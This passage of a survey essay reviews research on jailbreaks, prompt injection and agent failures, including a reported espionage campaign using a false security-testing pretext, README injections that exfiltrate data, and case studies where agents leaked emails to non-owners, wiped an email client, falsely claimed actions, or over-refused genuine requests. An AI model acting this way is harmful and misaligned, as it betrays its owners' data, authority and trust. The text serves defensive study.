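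If a developer raises *w* to 4, the model resists two of the three disguised requests, but it also refuses the legitimate deletion, which is over-refusal. The higher weight also protects less against attacks that lower *D* than against attacks that raise *H*. To succeed by raising *H*, an attacker must add more than *wD* − *H*, which increases from 2 to 8 when *w* goes from 2 to 4. To succeed by lowering *D*, an attacker must remove more than *D* − *H*/*w*, which increases only from 1 to 2. However large *w* becomes, this second threshold can never exceed *D* itself, which is 3, because the weight has no effect on harm that the model doesn't perceive.

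An attacker can make a request seem less harmful without encoding it, by lying about its purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored, had used Claude Code for espionage against about thirty organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity company. They also divided the operation into technical tasks that looked routine individually.

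Security firms probe their clients' networks with permission, and their requests can look exactly like the attackers'. In the toy model, the false story reduced *D* and probably raised *H*, since testing defences is useful work. Splitting up the operation reduced *D* further, because any single task revealed little about the operation's purpose. The account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers misused, and we can't infer from one campaign how often such a story works. But the campaign shows that a jailbreak with no technical trickery in its wording can contribute to serious harm.

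### From refusing in words to refusing in action

The same conflict can arise in more places when a model acts as an agent. In the browser test that Shahriar and colleagues cite, GPT-4o complied with direct harmful requests far more often than it had in chat. The requests were undisguised, so the increase came from the change of setting and not from anything the attacker did to raise *H* or lower *D*.

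Mismatched generalisation is a plausible reason. Most of the refusals a model learns from are replies to a person's question. In a browser, the same harmful aim comes with page contents, tool descriptions and a record of earlier steps, and the model responds with a click or a form entry. The harm may also be spread so thinly across the steps that no single step resembles anything in the safety data. Competing objectives may add to the effect, since an agent's training rewards finishing the task, but the test can't separate these causes.

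In September, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) published a systematic review of 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, along with their own experiments. They insist on measuring separately whether a model refuses plain harmful prompts, whether it resists jailbreaks, and whether an agent built on it stays safe throughout a task.

How often a model refuses plainly harmful prompts does not predict how well it resists jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave harmful help on only 2.5% of plainly harmful prompts. On a different set of 50 harmful instructions, nine jailbreak methods succeeded 34% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 0% to 76% depending on the method.

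Mia and colleagues ran an agent on harmful tasks and used a language model to judge its plans, tool use, and final replies. Without an attack, 13% of final replies gave harmful help, but the judge rated 26% of the plans and 75% of the task-related tool interactions as unsafe. When they added an attack that targets planning by breaking a harmful goal into parts, unsafe plans rose to 91%, while harmful final replies fell slightly, to 12%. A defence called Self-Eval reduced harmful final replies to zero but left 94% of the plans unsafe.

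A safe final reply is most of what matters for a chatbot, but it may matter very little for the office assistant. If the assistant has already emailed the client list to a stranger, declining to help afterward doesn't bring the list back. Shahriar and colleagues' comparison of chat and browser therefore has a counterpart within a single run, because an agent can begin a task and then refuse it in its last sentence.

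These figures may not apply to frontier models, because both models in the experiments are small (the other is Qwen3.5-4B). In the default set-up, Qwen chose the tools even when Llama wrote the final reply, so the difference between tool use and replies may partly be a difference between the two models. The judge may also have counted some harmless searches as unsafe. Even so, a test based only on final replies cannot detect an unsafe action.

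### When the task itself needs harmful content

In most jailbreaks, someone disguises a harmful request. In March 2026, Wu and colleagues first described a failure that requires no harmful request, which they called *Internal Safety Collapse*. A model shows it when it refuses a direct request for some harmful text but produces the same text after working out that a programming task can't be completed without it.

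One of their examples is a program that tests a classifier for toxic language. This is ordinary professional work, but it requires toxic examples. The model finds that these are missing, infers from the program and its error messages what they must contain, and writes them. The user can trigger this just by asking the model to finish the job.

The researchers compared this set-up with 14 established jailbreak methods, using the same harmful requests and scoring. Across Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, the strongest established method got seriously harmful output 51% of the time, while the programming tasks, presented in a single chat prompt, averaged 92%.

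They also varied how well the harmful content suited the task. GPT-5.2 produced it 97% of the time in a genuine classifier test, 43% in an invented task with no real tool behind it, and 23% in a question-answering task that gave no reason for harmful answers. DeepSeek-V3.2's rates varied less, at 98%, 94% and 73%.

The toy model can explain this result in two ways. A good reason for the content might lower the perceived harm, or the drive to complete the task might outweigh a harm that the model still perceives. Wu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of one model that exposes it, and found cases where the agent recognised the content as harmful but still satisfied the program's checks. This favours the second explanation for those cases, though written reasoning is an imperfect record of why a model acts. It also fits their suggestion that training with rewards for passing tests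 strengthens the drive to complete a task.

Moving from chat to an agent with a working command line affected models differently. Averaged over three tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate rose from 88% to 92%, while Grok 4.1's fell from 97% to 74%. The researchers suggest that a model refuses more readily when the harmful requirements appear all at once than when they emerge step by step. This could explain Claude's small rise, but not why Grok and Gemini did better as agents. The change varies by model, so adding a fixed amount to a model's chat failure rate won't reliably give its failure rate as an agent.

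One can reasonably object to calling all of this a failure, because someone who maintains a toxicity classifier needs toxic examples, and a model that refused to write them would be failing a legitimate user. Wu and colleagues used generated examples to raise one classifier's score on a hate-speech test by 30 to 38 percentage points, and they concede that the line between this failure and acceptable use depends on context. But the requests behind their main comparison came from a standard set of harmful behaviours, and the scoring counted only the most harmful grade of answer. A working answer to a criminal's question is as useful to the criminal in a data file as in a chat window.

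The 92% also doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers built the tasks to provoke the failure and discarded candidates that didn't provoke it in any of five test models. They measured harm in detail for only three of their 53 tasks. They found the behaviour in every model they tested, including individual cases in releases as recent as Claude Fable 5. This shows that the behaviour is possible in current models but provides little evidence of how often it occurs.

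### Training a model to ignore the disguise

A model that refuses a plain harmful request but answers a disguised version can already produce the right response. *Consistency training* uses the model's own good responses as training data. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model refused when they were plain but answered when they came in a jailbreak. They then trained the model to answer each jailbreak with its own refusal of the plain request. The method needs only about a thousand pairs of jailbreaks and refusals, and nobody has to write the refusals.

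In the toy model, this corrects *D* without changing *w*. A disguise that previously lowered the perceived harm from 3 to 0.5 would no longer do so, and in theory the legitimate deletion would be unaffected.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the training cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The share of these that the model answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one set and from 98.1% to 73.1% on the other.

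That drawback is real but probably overstated. The two sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, chosen because they look dangerous, so the bookkeeper's ordinary work would suffer much less. Irpan and colleagues also left out the usual countermeasure, mixing in examples of harmless requests that the model should answer. They expect that adding these examples would fix the problem, but they didn't test this.

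A second version works on the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a prompt. It trains the model to process the last part of a disguised request much as it would process the plain one. This version kept Gemini's answer rate at 95.2% on the set where the first version had lowered it to 73.1%, but jailbreaks still succeeded 52.2% of the time on the harder test. Among these methods, the ones that gave Gemini strong protection also reduced its helpfulness the most.

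Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that the loss comes largely from how the model learns. A model that copies refusals recorded in advance tends to memorise their surface form. In their method, the model writes its own reply to the disguised request during training, and a frozen copy of the original model grades it token by token. The copy sees only the plain request. For each token *yₜ* the penalty is

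*δₜ* = log *π*(*yₜ* | disguised request) − log *π*₀(*yₜ* | plain request)

where both probabilities also take account of the reply so far. Suppose the model in training begins with an agreeable word to which it gives a probability of 0.5, and the frozen copy, looking at the plain request, would have given that word 0.01. The penalty is log 50, or about 3.9, and training pushes the model away from that opening. If the two agree, the penalty is zero and the model has nothing to unlearn.

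The researchers tested this on three small open models, using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each one. The attacker broke 97% of the undefended models' refusals. With the new method, the defence rate was close to 99%. The paper gives inconsistent defence rates for the older method of copying refusals, with an average of 87% in the abstract and about 95% in the results, so it is unclear how much better the new method resists attacks.

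The two methods differ much more clearly in their side effects. The older method reduced one of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while the new one preserved a substantial part of its ability. Han and colleagues also report that the older method made that model refuse far more harmless requests.

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced *safe-completion training*, which focuses on the safety of the model's reply instead of classifying the request. The training penalises replies that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards other replies according to how helpful they are. When a subject has both innocent and dangerous uses, the model can explain the general principles and leave out the operational detail. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, this made answers to such questions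 both safer and more helpful than refusal training had, and that the remaining failures were less severe. One drawback of the design is that professionals with a legitimate need for the omitted detail don't get it.

This approach reduces the conflict in conversation, where a reply can be partly helpful, but many of an agent's actions can't be partly carried out. The office assistant either deletes the client's record or leaves it, although a well-designed one might offer to archive it. Judging each reply separately also gives little protection against operators like GTG-1002, who made each step look acceptable.

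### How much of the conflict remains

Consistency training shows that developers can make a model much less vulnerable to disguises without simply making it refuse more of everything. This counts against the pessimistic reading of Wei and colleagues that jailbreaks are inherent in the way developers train models. But the evidence is weaker than a rate of 99% suggests, because Han and colleagues tested 100 held-out behaviours against an attacker with a fixed training budget, and a real attacker can keep trying or switch to a kind of disguise that neither side has used. Neither group tested agents that call tools.

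A harder problem is that consistency training assumes the added text is irrelevant. This is true of an injected opening or a string of Base64, but a statement of purpose sometimes should change the answer. If developers train a model to ignore every claim to be testing a client's defences, it will refuse real testers, but if they train it to believe such claims, it will help future attackers like GTG-1002. A tester and an attacker can send identical requests, so training on the text alone can't teach the model to tell them apart. The model, or the system around it, needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified account or a record that the client gave permission.

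Internal Safety Collapse is difficult for the same reason. Only the programming task can make the toxic examples appropriate, so a developer can't just treat the task as a wrapper to ignore. Someone has to decide which tasks justify which content.

Consistency training also requires that the model already refuse the plain version of a request. It can do little about requests that are harmless in content but come from the wrong person, because the model would be right to carry out the plain version for someone else.

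## When an agent helps someone it should not obey

Suppose a supplier emails the accounting firm's office assistant and asks for a list of everyone who has written to the firm this week. The bookkeeper could ask for the same list and get it. Sending it to the supplier is a failure only because the supplier has no authority over the firm's inbox. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the assistant should refuse the request no matter who makes it.

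### Forbidden requests and unauthorised requests

Siu and colleagues define this difference formally. They write *O* for the set of objectives an agent may pursue at all. Developers establish this set mainly through safety training. A jailbreak is a request for an objective outside *O*. Their example is a researcher who asks a biology agent how to weaponise anthrax. The agent should refuse even if he has logged in and really is a researcher.

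In a direct prompt injection, the objective is in *O* but conflicts with higher-priority instructions. For example, a customer might ask a service agent to explain a pricing algorithm that the company has told the agent to keep confidential. An internal auditor could ask the same question and deserve an answer. An agent could therefore resist every jailbreak and still give the algorithm to the customer.

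In an indirect injection, the instruction behind the agent's action comes from an unauthenticated source, and the action does not serve the user's task. Siu and colleagues include the second condition because people often want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. If a user asks for help with a recipe from a website, for example, the agent should use the recipe's oven temperature.

This rule is too lenient, as one of Siu and colleagues' own examples shows. An agent is ordering ingredients, and the recipe contains an instruction to use a particular payment method. They call following it a violation, because only the user may choose how to pay, even though the purchase serves the task. But under their final formula, an agent may follow an instruction from any source if the action serves the task, so the purchase counts as secure. The same problem arises whenever an agent has a broad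 job. If the firm has told its assistant to deal with incoming mail, then sending the supplier his list arguably serves the task.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a review that introduces a taxonomy of injections called PIAtlas, draws the boundary differently. It defines a jailbreak by its goal, getting content that safety training forbids, and an injection by its method, overriding the instructions of an application or user. An attack can be both, but it is not an injection if there are no instructions to override. The supplier's polite email is hard to classify under these definitions too. If the firm never wrote a rule about who may see the inbox, his request is not a jailbreak and not clearly an injection, but the firm still loses its data.

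### The confused deputy

Security researchers had a name for this kind of failure long before LLMs. In 1988, Norman Hardy described the *confused deputy*, a program that someone induces to misuse its own authority on their behalf. Siu and colleagues adapt the idea to agents. Let *R* be the set of permitted accesses. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ *R*, but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

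Suppose the bookkeeper asks the office assistant for everyone's salary. She has logged in as herself, but the firm doesn't let her open the payroll files. The assistant can open them because it needs them for other work, but when it acts for her, it should use her permissions rather than its own.

Conventional software can tie each request to an account and check that account's permissions. An LLM agent often has a single set of credentials and reads text from several people, so it can easily lose track of who made a request and what that person is allowed to do.

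*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates three questions that an agent may treat as one: who is asking, whether evidence supports what they claim, and whether the user has permitted the action. A genuine colleague with accurate facts can still ask for something that nobody has authorised, so verifying identity settles only the first question.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

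Developers have tried to deal with this by training models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of the channels through which text reaches the model. OpenAI researchers described such training in 2024. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the ranking from several companies' documents. The last column of the table applies the ranking to the accounting firm.

| Authority | Channel | At the accounting firm |
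|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The model developer's hard rules and safety training | The ban on helping with weapons |
| Full | The platform provider's system prompt | The AI company's own instructions |
| High | The developer's or operator's prompt | The firm's standing instructions |
| Medium | The user's messages | The bookkeeper's request |
| Low or none, depending on the company | The model's own earlier text | The assistant's notes to itself |
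| None | Tool outputs, documents, web pages and messages from other agents | A supplier's email |

By default, text from a lower channel must not override an instruction from a higher one, however authoritative the text sounds. The supplier's email has no authority under this rule, so the assistant should treat a request in it as information about what the supplier wants.

The hierarchy has a gap because it ranks channels rather than people. If an agent's owner and a stranger both write to it in the same group chat, their messages may arrive through the same channel and have the same rank. The agent then has to work out from names and context which of them to obey.

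Attackers can also fake a higher-authority channel through *structural spoofing*, which means formatting text to look as if it came from the system or from an earlier turn of the conversation. Damianakis and Psounis found this in 35% of the 4,663 attack templates they labelled from published benchmarks. They found it in 76% of the 4,000 they labelled from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could adapt to its defences. They also report that fake formatting markers in a tool's output can override the role hierarchy.

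*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of how well current models keep to the ranking. It simulates more than 30 applications in which an agent looks after someone's money and data. A fraudster, played by GPT-5.4, sends the agent messages but can't alter its system prompt or tool outputs. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised transfer or leaks sensitive information. The fraudster uses only persuasion in one condition and adds direct orders to ignore safety rules in the other. If a model ranked sources perfectly, those orders would not make attacks succeed more often.

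On the Chinese-language tasks, the added orders raised the attack success rate for eight of 11 models and lowered it for the other three. The table shows five of the 11 models.

| Model | Persuasion only | Persuasion with injected orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% |

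He and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 became more defensive once it detected the injected orders, which would explain why a cruder attack did worse. The two GPT models did well against persuasion but much worse when the orders were added. The ranking therefore influences current models, but it is far from reliable. A model's resistance to persuasion is also a poor guide to its resistance to orders.

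### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of agents obeying the wrong people. In February they set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instruction files.

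Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, often trying to break them. They describe eleven case studies and several attempts that failed.

The agents mostly did what non-owners asked. The two Opus agents listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner, without involving the owner. Many of these requests came with no reason and did not benefit the owner, whose computing budget they used up. Shapira and colleagues observed that the agents carried out nearly any request that did not look harmful.

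The largest disclosure began when a technical fault sent a researcher's email to an agent called Ash astray, and he raised the problem on Discord. He rejected the fixes Ash suggested and accused it of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. Then he said time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, saying he could filter the list faster himself. Ash sent him 124 records with the sender and subject of each, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text as well, Ash sent him the contents of nine emails unrelated to him.

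In another test, the researchers gave an agent called Jarvis a fictional owner and planted the owner's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in his email. A non-owner asked for the Social Security number, and Jarvis refused. When the same person asked for the full email, Jarvis sent it unredacted, although he had no more right to the email than to the number. Jarvis seems to have reacted to how sensitive the request sounded rather than to who made it. Refusal training could easily produce this pattern, since it teaches a model which content to withhold but little about whom to withhold it from.

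When a non-owner asked another agent, Doug, to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused. But it revealed the owner's private email address during the exchange.

In one case, a researcher told Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and she asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked her to confirm.

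Ash then wiped its local email client and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner had to reinstall the client, and he could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash had asked for confirmation twice, which is normally good practice before a drastic step, but it had asked someone with no authority over the email account. (Agents can also do disproportionate damage at the request of their own users, with no such confusion over authority.)

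Non-owners could also waste an owner's resources. One asked two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did so for about an hour. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete.

Shapira and colleagues also report a case of *identity spoofing*, in which someone poses as the owner. They warn against treating a displayed identity as proof of authority. Spoofing differs from the other cases because even an agent that obeyed only its owner would still obey a convincing impostor.

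The agents did resist some attempts. They recognised a malicious instruction broadcast to several agents as a policy violation, and they refused to help forge emails. When asked to tamper with data, one agent kept to the access its interface allowed instead of modifying the files directly. Agents also rejected a social engineering attempt and warned each other about a suspicious request to browse their configuration files. Most of these requests look suspicious whoever makes them, which fits the pattern in the Jarvis case.

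Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. They also did not give the two models matched tests, so the cases don't show which one is safer. And they ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, which state that the agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. A defender of OpenClaw could fairly object that this setup exposed the agents to attack. But an agent that reads email receives messages from strangers however carefully its owner configures the chat server, and people who install such software at home may not follow the recommendations either.

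### Persuasion and pressure

The researchers who extracted data from Ash and Jarvis used urgency, blame and a claim of shared work, tactics that fraudsters also use on people. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) found that persuasive framing, including appeals to authority and to earlier commitments, can make models comply more often. The requests in that study were objectionable no matter who made them, so the result applies more directly to jailbreaks than to requests from the wrong person.

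Boots tested a request that was wrong only because the user had not authorised it. His agents, all copies of the small model Qwen3-4B, worked together to prepare a short factual brief. The coordinating agent first agreed to prepare the brief. Another agent then proposed releasing it externally, which the user had not authorised. In half the cases, this agent asked the coordinator to consider the proposal on its merits, and in the other half it appealed to the coordinator's earlier agreement, which covered only preparation.

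The coordinator requested the unauthorised release in 26 of 60 cases (43%) without the appeal and in 58 of 60 (97%) with it. Boots matched the cases in pairs, and in 32 pairs the coordinator requested the release only when the appeal was present. The appeal never had the opposite effect. The coordinator reported the facts accurately throughout, so a test of the brief's accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

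A claim of authority made no measurable difference, but the experiment had little chance of detecting one. The coordinator never marked an unsupported figure as verified, with or without the claim. It asked for unapproved releases in all 60 cases under both conditions, so the claim could not have raised that rate.

These appeals are common in real attacks. In the PIAtlas taxonomy, an injection counts as social engineering if it tries to justify its request in ordinary sentences, by saying something about who is writing or about real circumstances. Damianakis and Psounis divide this family into seven techniques:

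- claims of authority
- emotional appeals
- urgency and threats
- pretexts
- appeals to commitment
- social proof, or the claim that others have already agreed
- argument and obligation

They found at least one of these techniques in 29.5% of the benchmark templates and in 67% of those from LLMail-Inject. People who can see a defence in action may rely on persuasion more than benchmark designers do. However, these figures measure how often attackers use the techniques, not how often the techniques work. Only about 2% of the contest's distinct submissions achieved their goal. Two of the agent benchmarks in the review contain no social engineering, so a good score on either is not evidence of resistance to it.

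He and colleagues directly measured how often fraud succeeds, using 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, that draw on documented frauds and advice from anti-fraud specialists. The fraudster typically builds trust, asks for something small such as a parking fee, and works up to a large payment. Persuasion alone succeeded on 16.9% of the Chinese tasks against GPT-6 and on 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On the English tasks, which the researchers didn't run on GPT-6, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

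The ranking changed between Chinese and English. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 18.1% in Chinese to 43.1% in English, while Gemini 3.1's fell from 52.5% to 38.8%. The two sets of tasks also differ in culture and applications, so language may not be the whole cause. Still, a company that tests its agent in one language shouldn't assume the result will hold in another.

### Instructions the user asked the agent to follow

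Sometimes the user tells the agent to follow a stranger's text. Software projects usually come with a README, a file that explains how to install and use them. A developer who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow that file, although the hierarchy gives documents no authority. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker adds an instruction to the README to copy private data off the machine.

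They planted such instructions in 500 real README files and gave samples of these to a commercial agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7. An attack counted as a success only if the private data reached an outside server. The success rate reached 85%. Direct commands worked better than suggestions, which the agent tended to skip as optional. Moving the instruction to a linked page made it more effective, but success declined once it was more than two links away.

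The method of sending the data also mattered. In small tests of seven attempts each, the agent sent the data by email at most 29% of the time, while several file-transfer methods worked every time at some link depths. Kao and colleagues suggest that agents treat email as risky but miss the same danger in ordinary file operations. Jarvis similarly refused to give out the number but would send the whole email.

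In 46% to 79% of cases in a separate simulation, four models called a function that would have leaked data. All the models in the study are now old, so the rates are mostly of historical interest.

The researchers also asked 15 people to read three of the files each and mark sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. None of them identified the planted instruction as suspicious. This suggests that an agent can't always rely on a human having checked the file first. However, the participants were reviewing for clarity and had no warning of an attack, so a reader who was alert to one might notice the instruction.

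The user has authorized the agent to follow some of the README's instructions, and the agent has to judge which ones. An agent that ignored all instructions in documents would be safe from this attack, but it couldn't follow a README to install software.

### Too helpful, or unable to tell who is asking?

One explanation for all these cases is that the agent is too helpful. It has, or could get, enough information to see that the requester lacks authority, but it helps anyway because its training rewarded helping. Another explanation is that the agent can't reliably tell who is asking. Developers can reduce excess helpfulness by retraining the model, but an agent that can't identify people needs authenticated accounts and permission records from the system around it.

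Boots comes closest to separating them. In a further experiment, the software authenticated every sender and showed the coordinator an accurate record of what the user had permitted. If missing information caused the failures, this should have eliminated most of them. Each row of the table covers 80 attacks and 80 legitimate tasks.

| What the coordinator received | Unauthorised requests under attack | Legitimate tasks completed |
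|---|---|---|
| Sender's identity and permission record | 47.5% | 100% |
| The same, plus the origin of each report | 76.3% | 100% |
| The same, plus evidence checks and instructions to check | 15.0% | 100% |

The coordinator could see who was asking and what the user allowed, but it still made unauthorised requests in almost half the attacks. Showing it where reports came from made this worse, and the experiment doesn't show why. It improved most when the software gave it the results of evidence checks and told it to check the scope of its permission. In that setup it also completed every legitimate task, including 40 that required an approved release, so it had not just become reluctant to act.

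This is good evidence against the idea that agents only need to know who is asking. But it comes from one small model on two fictional tasks, and a larger model might make better use of the same records. The improved condition also combined several changes, so we don't know which mattered.

The results of He et al. support the same conclusion. In the easier half of their tasks, the agent could check a story by contacting someone who would truthfully deny it, for example a family member. Across all the tasks, the 11 models checked an average of only 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, at 31.6%. GPT-6 had the lowest attack success rate but checked just 13.8%, so it seems to have been generally cautious without checking much.

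Attack success rose sharply at the difficulty level where checking became impossible, from which He and colleagues conclude that access to verification is the main defence. But the fraudster also gains detailed personal knowledge of the victim at that level, so either change could have caused the rise.

Some evidence supports the identity explanation. If excess helpfulness were the whole problem, making a model less helpful to strangers should solve it with little effect on genuine requests. When He et al. gave GPT-5.4 a prompt with safety instructions, the attack success rate fell from 18.1% to 0.6%, but the model refused 55% of genuine requests from real contacts, up from an already high 45%. It had become more suspicious without getting better at distinguishing attackers from real contacts.

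Excess helpfulness is also not to blame when a check gives an agent the wrong answer. At the hardest level of the test, accomplices have taken over the channels an agent would use to verify a story. An agent that rightly contacts a relative may hear the fraudster's story confirmed and then proceed more confidently.

The two causes seem to work together. Agents can often check a requester's authority, but they are so ready to help that they act without checking. When they can't check, making them less helpful only means that they obey fewer strangers but refuse more legitimate users. Failing to check when they can is probably the easier problem to fix, because developers can reward agents for checking.

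### Training an agent to check

He and colleagues tried this with META-SEA. An attacking model designs new frauds, tries them on the agent and keeps notes on what worked. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step for verifying a claim or resisting pressure and a penalty for a dangerous action such as a transfer. At the end of the conversation, it gains 1 point if the attack failed and loses 0.5 if the attack succeeded. The researchers kept the 320 human-written tasks out of training.

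After training, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B, the weakest model in the comparison, fell from 84.3% to 38.8% on the Chinese tasks, and the average loss per task fell from ¥3,536 to ¥562. The share of claims the model checked rose from 9.9% to 24.7%. With injected orders added, attacks still succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% before training.

The agent also made fewer false claims about its own actions, such as saying it had called the police when it had not. The count fell from 120 to 37. Several other defences increased such claims. For example, a safety prompt cut the attack success rate of another model, GLM-5, from 61.8% to 36.9%, but raised its count of false claims from 187 to 221.

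Training reduced the share of legitimate requests the model completed. The researchers built harmless counterparts to the frauds, in which real contacts make genuine requests. The untrained Qwen3-8B completed all of these but checked first in at most 12.5% of cases. The trained version completed 87.5%, including 77.5% that it checked first. It wrongly refused 5%, so refusals probably account for less than half of the requests it didn't complete.

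This is a reasonable drawback for an agent that handles payments, and a much smaller one than GPT-5.4's refusal of almost half the genuine requests. But the harmless tasks were easy for an agent that checks, because every contact was available and confirmed the request. In ordinary life, relatives may not answer the phone, so the trained agent might refuse or stall much more often.

The reduction in successful attacks also has limits. He et al. describe the trained model as comparable to closed-source models. Its attack success rate of 38.8% is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 35.0%, but more than twice GPT-6's. In a smaller follow-up test, longer training didn't help. Attack success was lowest, at 40%, after five rounds and was back up to 45% after seven.

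An agent that still falls for more than a third of frauds needs a check that doesn't depend on its judgement. In Boots's experiments, separate software compared every requested action with the user's actual permissions and blocked all the unauthorised ones, including those the coordinator still requested after it was given extra help with checking. Such software can only enforce permissions somebody has recorded. The firm would have to specify who may ask for the list before the software could stop the office assistant from sending it to the supplier.

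## Harm that needs no attacker

A permission check stops requests from people who have no right to make them. It helps much less when an authorized bookkeeper asks the office assistant to tidy up a client's folder and the assistant deletes records that the firm has to keep. Nobody meant any harm, and the assistant caused it while doing its job.

### Misreading a harmless request

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure in *computer-use agents*, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It defines an *unintended behaviour* as an unsafe action that departs from what the user wanted, when the instruction was harmless and nobody had tampered with the computer. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a new account with restricted access, and the agent changes a login setting for the whole system, which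 makes every account easier to break into.

The definition leaves out plain mistakes, such as when an agent understands that it should save a file but clicks the wrong button. Jones and colleagues expect more capable models to make fewer of these. They count a harm only if the agent misunderstood the request and then worked towards the harmful result, which they judge partly from its written reasoning. They acknowledge that this evidence is shaky, and OpenAI's Operator, one of the agents they tested, doesn't show its reasoning. Either kind of error can destroy a firm's records, but the difference matters if the firm is counting on next year's model to solve the problem.

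Jones and colleagues classify the damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, and an accident can compromise any of these as badly as an attack can.

AutoElicit searches for harmless wordings of instructions that lead computer-use agents to cause harm. It starts from ordinary tasks in OSWorld, a standard test for these agents. For each task, a language model suggests something that could plausibly go wrong and rewords the instruction slightly to make that more likely. The agent then carries out the reworded task. If it does no harm, another model studies what happened and tries a new wording, for up to ten rounds. Other models check each wording and reject it if a real user would be unlikely to write it, if it has no safe reading, or if it asks for the harm outright.

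The researchers generated 361 starting points from 66 tasks. The table gives the share of starting points for which the search found a wording that led to harm, according to an automated judge.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (sample of 120) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs of the original instruction, so the new wording probably caused the harm. Most of the harm was moderate. The judge rated it high or critical for about 10% of the starting points with Haiku and 15% with Opus.

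These rates measure how often a search succeeded, so a firm can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary request will go wrong. Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed at least one rewording after the first. The automated judge also overreported harm. In tests of Opus 4.5 that used the starting points that had led to the most severe harm with Haiku, human review lowered one success rate from 93.3% to 56.7%, which is still high for benign requests.

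The researchers then grouped the successful wordings by shared features. One group was vague requests to clean up, which led agents to delete far too much. A human assistant would assume that tidying a folder doesn't include destroying the only copy of something. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents don't reliably assume they should preserve data or limit changes to what the task needs.

### Seeing the danger and carrying on

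In AutoElicit's cases, the agent got the request wrong. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where the request was clear and the danger lay in facts spread across different screens. Many of the agents saw these facts, and some recognized the danger but still took the harmful action.

In one task, a user asks the agent to deal with a colleague's email, which requests a spa session for a client. One page shows that the client is pregnant and has advice to avoid water above 38 °C. Another page shows that the session takes place in a hot tub at 40 °C. If *I* is the instruction and *o*₁ to *oₙ* are the screens the agent meets, every task satisfies

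harm(*I*) = false, harm(*oᵢ*) = false for every *i*, and harm(*I*, *o*₁, …, *oₙ*) = true

An agent that checks the instruction and each screen separately will find nothing wrong. Each of the 600 tasks has a harmless version, for example one where the tub is at 32 °C, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. The booking site's log records which pages the agent opened and what it booked, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

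In every run where the task led to the page with the decisive fact about the person, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash opened that page. It still made the harmful booking in 39% to 87% of those runs, depending on where the fact appeared and whether the model reasoned in writing before it acted. Reasoning lowered the rate considerably.

Reasoning models could usually recognise the danger. When shown the same pages and asked whether to proceed, they answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful bookings and only 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. Acting as agents, they still made 18% to 51% of the harmful bookings, and they had answered "stop" to most of the ones they made.

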